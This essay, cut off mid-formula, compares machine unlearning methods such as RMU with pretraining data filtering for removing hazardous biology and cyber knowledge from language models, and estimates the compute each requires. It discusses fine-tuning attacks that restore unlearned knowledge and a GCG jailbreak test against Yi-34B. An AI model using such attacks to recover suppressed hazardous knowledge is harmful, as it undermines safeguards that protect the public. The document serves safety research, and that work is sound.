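# Academic compute limits and the preference for unlearning over pretraining data filtering

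## Two ways to keep knowledge out of a language model

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the web. Some of that text contains knowledge a developer would rather the model not have, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to break into a power grid. There are two main ways to deal with this. Pretraining data filtering removes the unwanted text before training begins. Machine unlearning changes a model that has already trained on that text so that it loses the chosen knowledge, or at least stops showing it.

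Researchers have studied unlearning much more than filtering pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many unlearning methods, but the open studies of filtering for safety that it lists as concurrent used small models, with under 2 billion parameters. One possible reason is money. Anyone with a few graphics processors (GPUs) can download a trained model and try to remove knowledge from it, while a filtering experiment requires training new models from scratch.

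### Pretraining, checkpoints and open weights

A language model is a stack of layers containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Pretraining starts with random weights. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. Pretraining repeats this over the whole corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 50 billion in which instructive and specialist material made up a larger share. A model acquires most of what it can state about virology or French history during pretraining.

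A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Anyone who has one can keep training it on new text, which is called fine-tuning and usually takes a tiny fraction of the original effort. If the developer publishes the checkpoint, the model is open-weight. Anyone can then download it and fine-tune it however they like, and nobody can recall it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in text and get text back, so they can monitor requests, block some of them and replace the model later.

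Filtering therefore happens before pretraining starts and can only be done by the people who run it, whereas anyone with the checkpoint can apply unlearning after pretraining ends.

### Unlearning, with RMU as the example

Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, traces early unlearning research to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data. One person's influence is harder to delete from a trained network than a row is from a database, because it is spread across the weights along with everyone else's. The obvious remedy is to retrain without the data. Liu says people look for alternatives because retraining can be expensive and finding all the data to remove can take a lot of work. Later researchers applied unlearning to copyrighted books, toxic language and dangerous knowledge.

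The standard example of unlearning dangerous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the WMDP benchmark, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

RMU needs a forget set, which is text representing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text representing what the model should keep. For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers that the test's questions came from. For cybersecurity, they used passages from GitHub that a language model had rated as detailed offensive material. For the retain set, they settled on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected harmless text from the same fields, but RMU worked better when the retain set looked quite different from the forget set, because closely related text tended to teach the unwanted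 knowledge back.

The procedure then makes two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference and the other gets updated. As text passes through a model, every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU picks one fairly early layer, $\ell$, and works on the activations there. On forget text it pushes them toward a large random vector:

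$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage drawn from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the updated copy's activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector, drawn once at the start and then kept fixed, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The notation $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ means squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over passages.

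On retain text, the updated copy has to stay close to the frozen one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The symbols match those above, with $x_r$ a passage of length $L_r$ from the retain set and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ the original model's activations at the same layer. The full loss adds the two, with a weight $\alpha$ that says how much the retain text matters:

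$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

At the first step the two copies are identical, so the retain term is zero and only the forget term changes the weights. Once the updated copy drifts on Wikitext, the retain term pulls it back. For Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues used layer 7 with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. They changed weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers below it, and they searched over very short runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates.

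Li and colleagues suggest that this causes forgetting because later layers cannot process activations that have grown far too large. They had first tried a more elaborate method, CUT, which steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. When they tested its parts, they found that its effect came from the size of the activations and that a random direction worked just as well.

RMU did well by the benchmark's own measure. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam across 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model lost introductory virology along with the hazardous kind, as its accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%.

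### Filtering

O'Brien and colleagues give an example of filtering, also for biology. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in Li and colleagues' biology forget set, so both methods can start from the same examples of what to remove. They then searched the whole training corpus and flagged any document containing two or more of those terms. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. In a gentler version, used only for the last 50 billion tokens, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless.

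The classifier that did this labelling took less than 1% of the computation that went into training. Filtering as a whole takes far more computation because someone then has to train a model on the filtered corpus.

Testing a filter also requires a second model, trained on the unfiltered corpus with everything else the same. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether a filtered model scores badly on the hazardous questions because of the filter or because it was too small, or trained on too little text, to have learned the material anyway. O'Brien and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same architecture and 550 billion training tokens, repeating a little of the filtered text to make up for what they had removed. A downloaded model of similar size would be a poor control because its developer used different data and settings, which could affect the score. If the developer has published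 the complete corpus and recipe, a researcher might be able to train only the filtered model, but the comparison still depends on a second pretraining run that someone else paid for.

An unlearning experiment needs no pretraining run. The control is the downloaded checkpoint, and the treated model is the same checkpoint after a few hundred updates. If the settings work badly, the researcher can reload the original and try others, which is how Li and colleagues found their layer and $\alpha$. Trying a different filter requires repeating pretraining, or at least its final part.

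### What unlearning is supposed to imitate

The two methods have a closer connection than this suggests, because the usual formal definition of unlearning refers to a retrained model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, write $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ for the model that a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Given a forget set $\mathcal{S}$, an unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ should satisfy

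$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S})$$

where $\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S}$ is the dataset with the forget set taken out. The sign $\approx$ compares two distributions of models, since training twice with different random seeds gives slightly different weights. So a strict test needs many retrained models. Liu describes a 2023 competition whose organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones, which they could do because every model was a small image classifier.

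Triantafillou and colleagues think this definition fits privacy but not dangerous knowledge. If a developer removes ten virology papers from a corpus that has thousands of others, the retrained model will still answer most virology questions, so an unlearning method that matched it perfectly would leave the hazard in place. They call matching the retrained model "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for matching a model that never trained on any example of the concept, $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}})$, where $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ is every such example in the data. RMU aims at something like unlearning in this second sense, since Li and colleagues wanted a limited sample of papers to represent a whole field.

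The goal of filtering is to produce $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}})$. No filter catches every relevant document, so a real filtered model only approximates this target. A filtered model is still the closest approximation anyone can train, but researchers can complete an unlearning experiment without one.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a different distinction, between removing the influence of data from a model's weights and suppressing content in its outputs. Removal, in their sense, means training without the data from the start, or using a procedure with an equivalent guarantee. Suppression makes unwanted output less likely without guaranteeing anything about what the weights still contain. They classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, and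 think these methods have more in common with the training that makes chatbots polite than with removal.

Under this division, filtering removes knowledge and RMU suppresses it. Li and colleagues would have some grounds to object to calling RMU suppression. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models to see whether the right answers could still be recovered, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But they also concede that RMU, which modifies just three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, and one of their experiments suggests the same. When they fine-tuned an RMU-treated Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered.

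Removal has limits too. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can produce a phone number absent from its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like, and that someone can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included the passage with the answer. The boundaries of a concept are also hard to define. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer who deletes copyrighted pictures of Spiderman still has to decide what to do with photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween.

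### Tamper resistance

Recovery under fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, where an attacker has the weights and no time limit. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to bring the suppressed knowledge back. Other researchers had shown that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo unlearning when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a safeguard that would withstand hundreds of steps.

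Studies measure a protected model's resistance to fine-tuning in different ways. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They fine-tune each protected model on medical papers and count the tokens until its loss on unseen medical papers is as low as that of a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus. The attacker can use whichever learning rate and schedule reach that point fastest. O'Brien and colleagues instead fix the attack's size at up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and measure how much the benchmark score rises. Results from one measure can't be converted into the other, so a claim that a method is "ten times more resistant" means little unless the measure is given.

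A filtered model mostly never had the knowledge, so an attacker has to teach it, and "comes back" is a loose description. With an unlearned model, the attacker may only have to uncover knowledge that is still there. This difference is the main theoretical reason to expect filtering to resist attacks better.

### Did cost decide what got studied?

Li and colleagues discussed filtering in a few lines and raised two objections. The first was that most people who use a model have no say in its pretraining, which is an objection about access and therefore close to one about cost. The second was that a user can restore the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning. This objection is about whether filtering works, and it applies at least as strongly to RMU, as their own Mistral experiment showed. They set that result aside because they had closed models in mind, where a company can run unlearning again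 after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses it.

The preference for unlearning has possible explanations other than cost. Unlearning already had a research community that grew out of privacy law, where deletion requests arrive after training, too late for filtering. Researchers worried about closed models also have less reason to care about tamper resistance, where filtering should have its biggest advantage. If cost was the deciding factor, organisations that could afford pretraining runs should have been studying filtering while academics worked on unlearning, and academics should have taken up filtering once they found pretraining experiments small enough to afford.

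## What each kind of experiment costs and what academics can afford

Researchers count the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate for a language model is

$$C = 6PD$$

where $C$ is the total number of FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts the next token, it multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter per token, so this stage, called the forward pass, takes $2PD$ over the whole run. The training program then goes back through the layers, from last to first, to work out how each weight should change. At each layer it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs before it can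 move to the layer below. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass did, so the backward pass adds $4PD$.

O'Brien and colleagues measured a higher figure, $8.32PD$, for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in their filtering study. They put this down mainly to activation checkpointing, which has nothing to do with the checkpoints that developers publish. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of GPU memory. With activation checkpointing, the GPU stores only some of them and recalculates the rest when the backward pass gets to them. This amounts to roughly one extra forward pass, which brings the total to $8PD$. They don't say what makes up the remaining 0.32. Part of it is probably attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because $6PD$ leaves that out. (Their appendix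 also gives the backward pass as $2PD$, which must be a slip, since the total would then be $4PD$.)

For a model with 6.86 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, $8.32PD$ gives 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, while $6PD$ gives 2.26 × 10²². A lab that budgets with $6PD$ and then turns on activation checkpointing could therefore need nearly 40% more computation than it planned for.

### Three experiments in the same units

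Li and colleagues' longest RMU runs took 500 updates. Common settings for Zephyr-7B are four forget passages and four retain passages per update, with the biology passages cut off at 512 tokens. That makes about 2 million tokens over the whole run, half from each set. Training all 7 billion parameters on those tokens, and also running the frozen copy forward on the retain text, would take about 1.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. RMU takes less than this because it compares activations at layer 7 of 32 and changes weights in only three layers, so it skips most of the backward pass.

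A small pretraining run might train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. This takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the plain formula. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model nearly seven times as large on about 80 tokens per parameter.

| Experiment | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on a 7B model, 500 updates | 2 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.05 |
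| Pretraining one 1B model | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 60 |
| Pretraining one 6.9B model | 550 billion | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,632 |

An H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. The last row gives O'Brien and colleagues' figures. The FLOP and hours in the other two rows are calculated, and the hours assume that each experiment runs at 558 trillion FLOP per second on an H100, as their pretraining did. RMU's small batches would use the GPU less efficiently, so a real run would take somewhat longer than the three minutes in the table.

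On these figures, pretraining the 6.9B model once takes as much computation as about 300,000 RMU runs, or 260 runs of the 1B model. O'Brien and colleagues had 128 H100s and needed about five days per model. The same run would take about 81 days on a single machine with eight H100s.

An unlearning study involves more than one run, because researchers search for good settings and then attack the unlearned model to see whether the knowledge comes back. But trying a thousand RMU settings would take less compute than pretraining one 1B model. The attacks can take far more compute than the unlearning. By the plain formula, fine-tuning a 7B model on 300 million tokens, the size of O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than 100 times as much as one RMU run. That is still only about six H100-hours, and a filtering study has to run the same attacks in addition to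 pretraining.

An experiment can need more GPU memory than a lab has, even when the lab can afford the computation. During training, the GPU has to hold the model's weights, plus the gradients (the calculated changes) and the optimiser's running records for every weight being updated. RMU updates only three layers, so it needs little memory for gradients and optimiser records, and two Nvidia A40 cards with about 90 GB of memory in total are enough for a 7B model.

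Some post-training methods need much more compute than RMU. One is TAR, a safeguard that Tamirisa and colleagues built to withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because it required so much compute. They also thought it was delicate, and earlier tests had found that it damaged the model's other abilities. So the most widely used unlearning methods need little compute, but a serious attempt at tamper resistance can require more.

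### Where the money goes in a filtering study

O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. Four of their released models went through the 500-billion-token stage separately, one on unfiltered text and three on text filtered to different degrees. They then trained these on different versions of the last 50 billion tokens to get six complete models.

Training these six took 2.3 trillion tokens, equivalent to a little over four full runs, or about 65,000 H100-hours. If nothing else had used the contract, each full run would have cost roughly $114,000. The actual price was probably lower, because the contract would also have covered any runs they discarded. The contract didn't cover all their computing. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the GPUs they used to develop the filters, and the fine-tuning attacks ran on Isambard, a British research cluster.

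The most compute-intensive version of the filter, which applied the classifier to the whole corpus, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or only 0.83% of one training run. About two thirds of that went into running Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, to generate data for building the filter. Classifying the flagged documents took less than a third.

But the FLOP count understates the filter's cost. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the GPU time for one pretraining run. The GPUs must have done much less arithmetic per second than in pretraining, perhaps because they were waiting for data. A group that pays by the hour also pays for idle GPUs, so it would spend about 18% of the cost of a pretraining run on the filter, not the roughly 1% that the FLOP count suggests.

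The share also depends on the size of the model, and "less than 1%" applies to a large run. Building and applying a filter that uses 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP takes more than twice as much compute as pretraining the 1B model in the table. A small lab could use less, because it wouldn't need to classify 550 billion tokens and could skip the classifier and use only a list of keywords, which runs on ordinary processors.

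Even at 18%, the filter was a small part of the bill next to the pretraining runs that tested it.

### Repeated runs

A filtering experiment needs at least one filtered model and one unfiltered model, but part of any difference between the two may be chance, because the random seed also affects the weights. A more careful study might compare three filter strengths against no filter and train three models for each of the four conditions, or twelve in total. At 6.9B parameters, that works out to about 188,000 H100-hours, or two years and eight months on a machine with eight H100s. The same machine could train twelve of the 1B models in less than four days, and a single H100 could complete twelve RMU runs in about 40 minutes.

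Repetition multiplies every cost by the same factor, so the ratio between the methods doesn't change. But a student can repeat an RMU run twelve times in an afternoon without asking for approval, while each extra 6.9B run needs its own funding.

O'Brien and colleagues had to economise even with their contract, and none of their released models repeats another with a new seed. Four of their filter settings gave average biology scores within about one percentage point of each other, and without repeats, nobody can tell whether their ranking is due to chance. The gap of about nine points between those models and the unfiltered one is much less likely to be due to chance.

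They also saved compute in other ways. Because several models shared the same 500-billion-token stage, they could try another filter on the final 50 billion tokens with about an eleventh of the compute of a full run. They chose the settings for their keyword list by testing how well it sorted labelled documents, which requires no pretraining. For the classifier, they chose a threshold that removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage and did little further tuning, to avoid overfitting. They trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, then used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments.

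Testing filters on labelled documents is sensible, but it doesn't show how strong a filter should be. If a filter misses 2% of the relevant documents, a model may still be able to learn the subject from them, depending on what they contain.

### What academics had

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the computing available for their own projects (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some of the better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. These were mostly Nvidia A100s, the data-centre generation before the H100, or cheaper desktop cards such as the RTX 3090. Only 10% of respondents had access to any H100s.

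Few of them could rent more compute, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. One respondent reported waiting two to three days for GPUs on a shared university cluster, and 41% said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines, so each job had to fit on one.

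Most respondents used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run existing ones or train small ones. Only 17% ran pretraining experiments, and those were on models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. So in early 2024, the typical academic already had enough compute for RMU, but few were doing the kind of pretraining that a filtering study requires.

The fifty respondents were recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so they aren't a random sample, and the averages hide large differences. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop and no cluster, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s through a national programme. At O'Brien and colleagues' rate, that many H100s would do the computation for one of their 6.9B models in less than two hours.

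An earlier and larger survey suggests that the shortage of computing may not have been limited to academics. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 language-processing researchers in universities and companies for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. Among those who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. In the past year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run experiments important to a project because they lacked computing.

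Lee and colleagues found no clear gap in GPU numbers between industry and academia. They sorted respondents into five job groups, including students, academic group leaders and researchers at large companies. An overall test indicated some difference among the groups, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

But fifteen respondents had more than 100 GPUs each, and together they had 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey. Researchers at large companies were the most likely to have unusually many. A test that compares averages can easily miss a real difference when a few values are far larger than the rest, and the largest values are the ones that matter for pretraining. An ordinary company researcher in 2021 may have had no more GPUs than an ordinary academic, and neither could have trained a 7B model from scratch, which only a few organisations had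 enough GPUs to do.

### Which experiments fit

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic hardware would need to pretrain several well-known models. For each combination of model and hardware, they timed three forward and backward passes and three weight updates, then multiplied up to the length of the full run. They tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques and kept the fastest. The models included Pythia, a family of open models with published training recipes, and O'Brien and colleagues copied the architecture of Pythia-6.9B for their own models. Their estimates, in days, include these:

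| Model | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

Training Pythia-1B on four A100s would have taken 41 days with default software settings and 18 with the best ones. For the Pythia models, dividing a model's FLOP by the GPU manufacturer's advertised speed gave training times about a sixth of those achieved with default settings. A lab that planned a project this way could run out of GPU time with most of the training still to do.

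The Pythia recipe uses about 300 billion tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' runs use 550 billion. Scaling up to 550 billion tokens raises the time on eight H100s from 32 days to 59, and the time on four A100s to about 310 days. O'Brien and colleagues' measured speed implies 81 days on eight H100s. The ratio of 59 to 81 is close to 6 to 8.32, so activation checkpointing could account for the difference, although the two groups also used different software.

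Training both a filtered model and its control would keep eight H100s busy for more than five months, or four A100s for about 20 months. Hardly any of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents could have done this. For anyone who already owned the machine, time would have been a bigger problem than money. By their prices, a server with eight H100s cost about $250,000. If it lasts five years and never sits idle, the 81 days needed for one model cost about $11,000, before electricity and staff. That is about a tenth of the $114,000 per run from the contract. But a university group that owned such a server would have had to keep everyone else off it for five months, while a student with the same machine could finish an unlearning paper in a week or two.

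Each model in the 1B experiment would take a little over one day to train on four A100s, or about five days on four RTX 3090s. This estimate scales Khandelwal and colleagues' times for Pythia-1B from 300 billion tokens down to 20 billion. A filtered model and its control would take two and a half days on the A100s. The twelve-model version would take about two weeks, which the better-equipped respondents could have managed. Khandelwal and colleagues put the hardware cost of the full Pythia-1B run at $600 to $800, so the shorter run would cost around $50.

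Some academics may have avoided pretraining without knowing that small runs were this cheap. Khandelwal and colleagues think many assume they can't pretrain at all. They also see the lack of common knowledge about costs as an obstacle, because students and supervisors can't plan an experiment or write a grant application without an estimate, and they point to a gap in expertise with larger training runs. As a result, they say, groups often skip controlled pretraining experiments, and the field takes longer to find out why something works. They give an example from computer vision, where researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that connects images with text, to the type of loss it trained with. It took more than two years for controlled experiments to show that the loss mattered less than researchers had thought.

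The smaller experiment may not work for dangerous knowledge, because a small model may learn too little of it for a filter to make a visible difference. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9B model got only 53% on WMDP's biology questions after training on 550 billion tokens. A 1B model trained on 20 billion tokens would probably score close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without a filter. A group that wanted to compare filtering with RMU on the usual benchmark needed a model with close to 6.9B parameters. It could have started with four GPUs if it had chosen an easier subject and a more sensitive measure, such as Glarou and Jaggi's loss on medical papers.

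## How released models and benchmarks drew researchers to unlearning

To test a new unlearning method, a researcher needs a model with knowledge to remove, text that represents this knowledge, a way to measure forgetting, and scores from other methods for comparison. Before 2024, most groups had to assemble these themselves. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, called the evaluation of unlearning "somewhat ad hoc", and Li and colleagues thought the lack of a public benchmark was holding back research on hazardous knowledge. Three benchmarks released in 2024, TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, gave researchers all four, mostly as free downloads.

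### TOFU: forgetting people who don't exist

For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They used invented people because no model could have read about them in pretraining, so the experimenter knows exactly what the model has learned about them and when. A first attempt, with a simple prompt and 50 authors, produced people born mostly in the 1970s whose book titles contained "tides" and "shadows". The researchers then chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs themselves, and took words for the titles from a database of real books.

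They then fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions. Llama's score on ROUGE, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and retain the rest.

This design also means that little compute is needed to produce the retrained model in the formal definition of unlearning. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the downloaded model on the retain set only, so it never saw the authors that the first copy had to forget. With 20 authors left out, this takes only about 560 updates. They wanted the benchmark to be accessible, and they called the design "a cheap way to conduct experiments on unlearning". They also listed it as a limitation, because the model learns about the authors in fine-tuning, whereas most of what a developer might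 want to remove comes from pretraining.

To compare the unlearned model with the one that never saw the authors, they used a quantity called the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a}\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $q$ is a question, $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five wrong answers with similar wording. $P$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponents correct for the answer's length in tokens. A model that has learned the correct answer gives it a higher probability than the wrong ones, so the ratio is low.

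The benchmark calculates this ratio for every forget question in both models, then runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means the test detected no clear difference between the two models. A high score is weaker evidence of forgetting on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions, because a test on 40 questions misses differences that a test on 400 would detect.

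A broken model can also get a high forget quality, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. The benchmark therefore has a second score, model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors. With a harmonic mean, one very low measurement pulls the whole score down.

### A new method as a new loss function

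Maini and colleagues supplied four simple methods for others to beat. Each one fine-tunes the model, and the main difference is in the loss. If $L(S)$ is the ordinary training loss averaged over a set $S$, with $S_F$ the forget set and $S_R$ the retain set, the first two are:

$$L_{\text{ascent}} = -L(S_F) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{difference}} = -L(S_F) + L(S_R)$$

Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting answers to the forget questions. Gradient difference does the same but also trains on the retain questions, to limit the damage. The third method replaces that added training with a penalty when the model's predictions on the retain questions differ from the original model's. The fourth trains the model to answer forget questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure".

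They ran all of this on two Nvidia A6000 cards, half as many GPUs as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use. A run on the smallest forget set takes only about six updates, since it goes through 40 questions five times in batches of 32.

None of the four methods got a forget quality above 0.05 on the smallest set, and on the larger sets, the models that scored well on forgetting had become unusable. These results made TOFU attractive to researchers with new ideas, since the methods to beat were weak and easy to run.

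Other groups soon adopted TOFU. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) ran its TOFU experiments on the fine-tuned Llama-2 model that Maini and colleagues had released, so even the first round of fine-tuning was unnecessary. Its method reached a forget quality of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 on the smallest set. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) followed the published recipe to fine-tune the same two base models. Replacing gradient ascent with a different loss preserved most of the model's utility, and adding a small set of carefully initialized trainable weights made unlearning more efficient. By the end of 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* described TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

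### WMDP: forgetting what a model learned in pretraining

WMDP tests knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining, so researchers don't need to fine-tune the model on that knowledge first. In one version of the paper, the benchmark has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four possible answers, so a program can mark them, and Li and colleagues ran the test with a standard evaluation program that other groups could also use.

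The public questions also let outsiders work on hazardous knowledge without handling the most sensitive material. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they thought too dangerous to publish. The two models they tested, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests, though from only two models, that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the private ones.

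Along with the questions, they released forget sets, code and unlearned models. They also released the retain texts from the same fields that they had decided not to use, in case someone could find a method that worked with them. Zephyr and Yi were already free to download. The scores to beat on Zephyr, from the version of the paper that presents CUT, RMU's predecessor, were:

| Test | Before unlearning | LLMU | SCRUB | SSD | CUT |
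|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (%) | 65.5 | 59.5 | 45.2 | 55.2 | 29.3 |
| Cybersecurity (%) | 42.9 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 45.2 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 57.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 1.00 | 7.09 | 5.48 | 7.20 |

LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are earlier unlearning methods, and MT-Bench tests how well a model holds a conversation. A good method should lower the first two rows to about 25% without changing the other two. Only CUT came close. Researchers new to the field therefore had one strong score to beat and an obvious weakness to work on, since CUT also removed knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security.

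The method scaled to Yi-34B because it changes weights in only three layers. Yi-34B's biology accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, and its MMLU score dropped by about four points. Li and colleagues also tested the model against GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. GCG got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one A100. They tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, too few to show much about how often such attacks fail, but the test used little enough compute that other groups could repeat it.

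Unlike TOFU, WMDP has no comparison model that never learned the material. Such a model would need its own pretraining run. WMDP's target is instead the score expected from guessing, so a researcher can complete the evaluation without knowing how a filtered model would score.

A researcher interested in filtering could have used the same questions and biology papers in 2024, but couldn't start from the downloaded models.

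### MUSE: real text and more demanding tests

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced TOFU's invented authors with news articles and the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on BBC articles published after the model's release, and ICLM-7B on the books, which weren't in its pretraining data. The forget set has about 0.8 million tokens for news and 1.1 million for books. Again, the "retrained" model used for comparison was only fine-tuned, on the retain text alone.

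MUSE measures whether the unlearned model can still repeat the forgotten text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. An unusually high loss on a passage can reveal this as easily as a low one. MUSE also measures how well the model performs on what it should remember, and how results change with larger forget sets and after several deletion requests in a row.

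Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested, six combine one of two forget losses with one of three ways of treating the retain set (nothing, ordinary training on it, or a penalty for changing predictions on it). One of the forget losses is gradient ascent. The other is negative preference optimisation, or NPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(x)}{f_{\text{target}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

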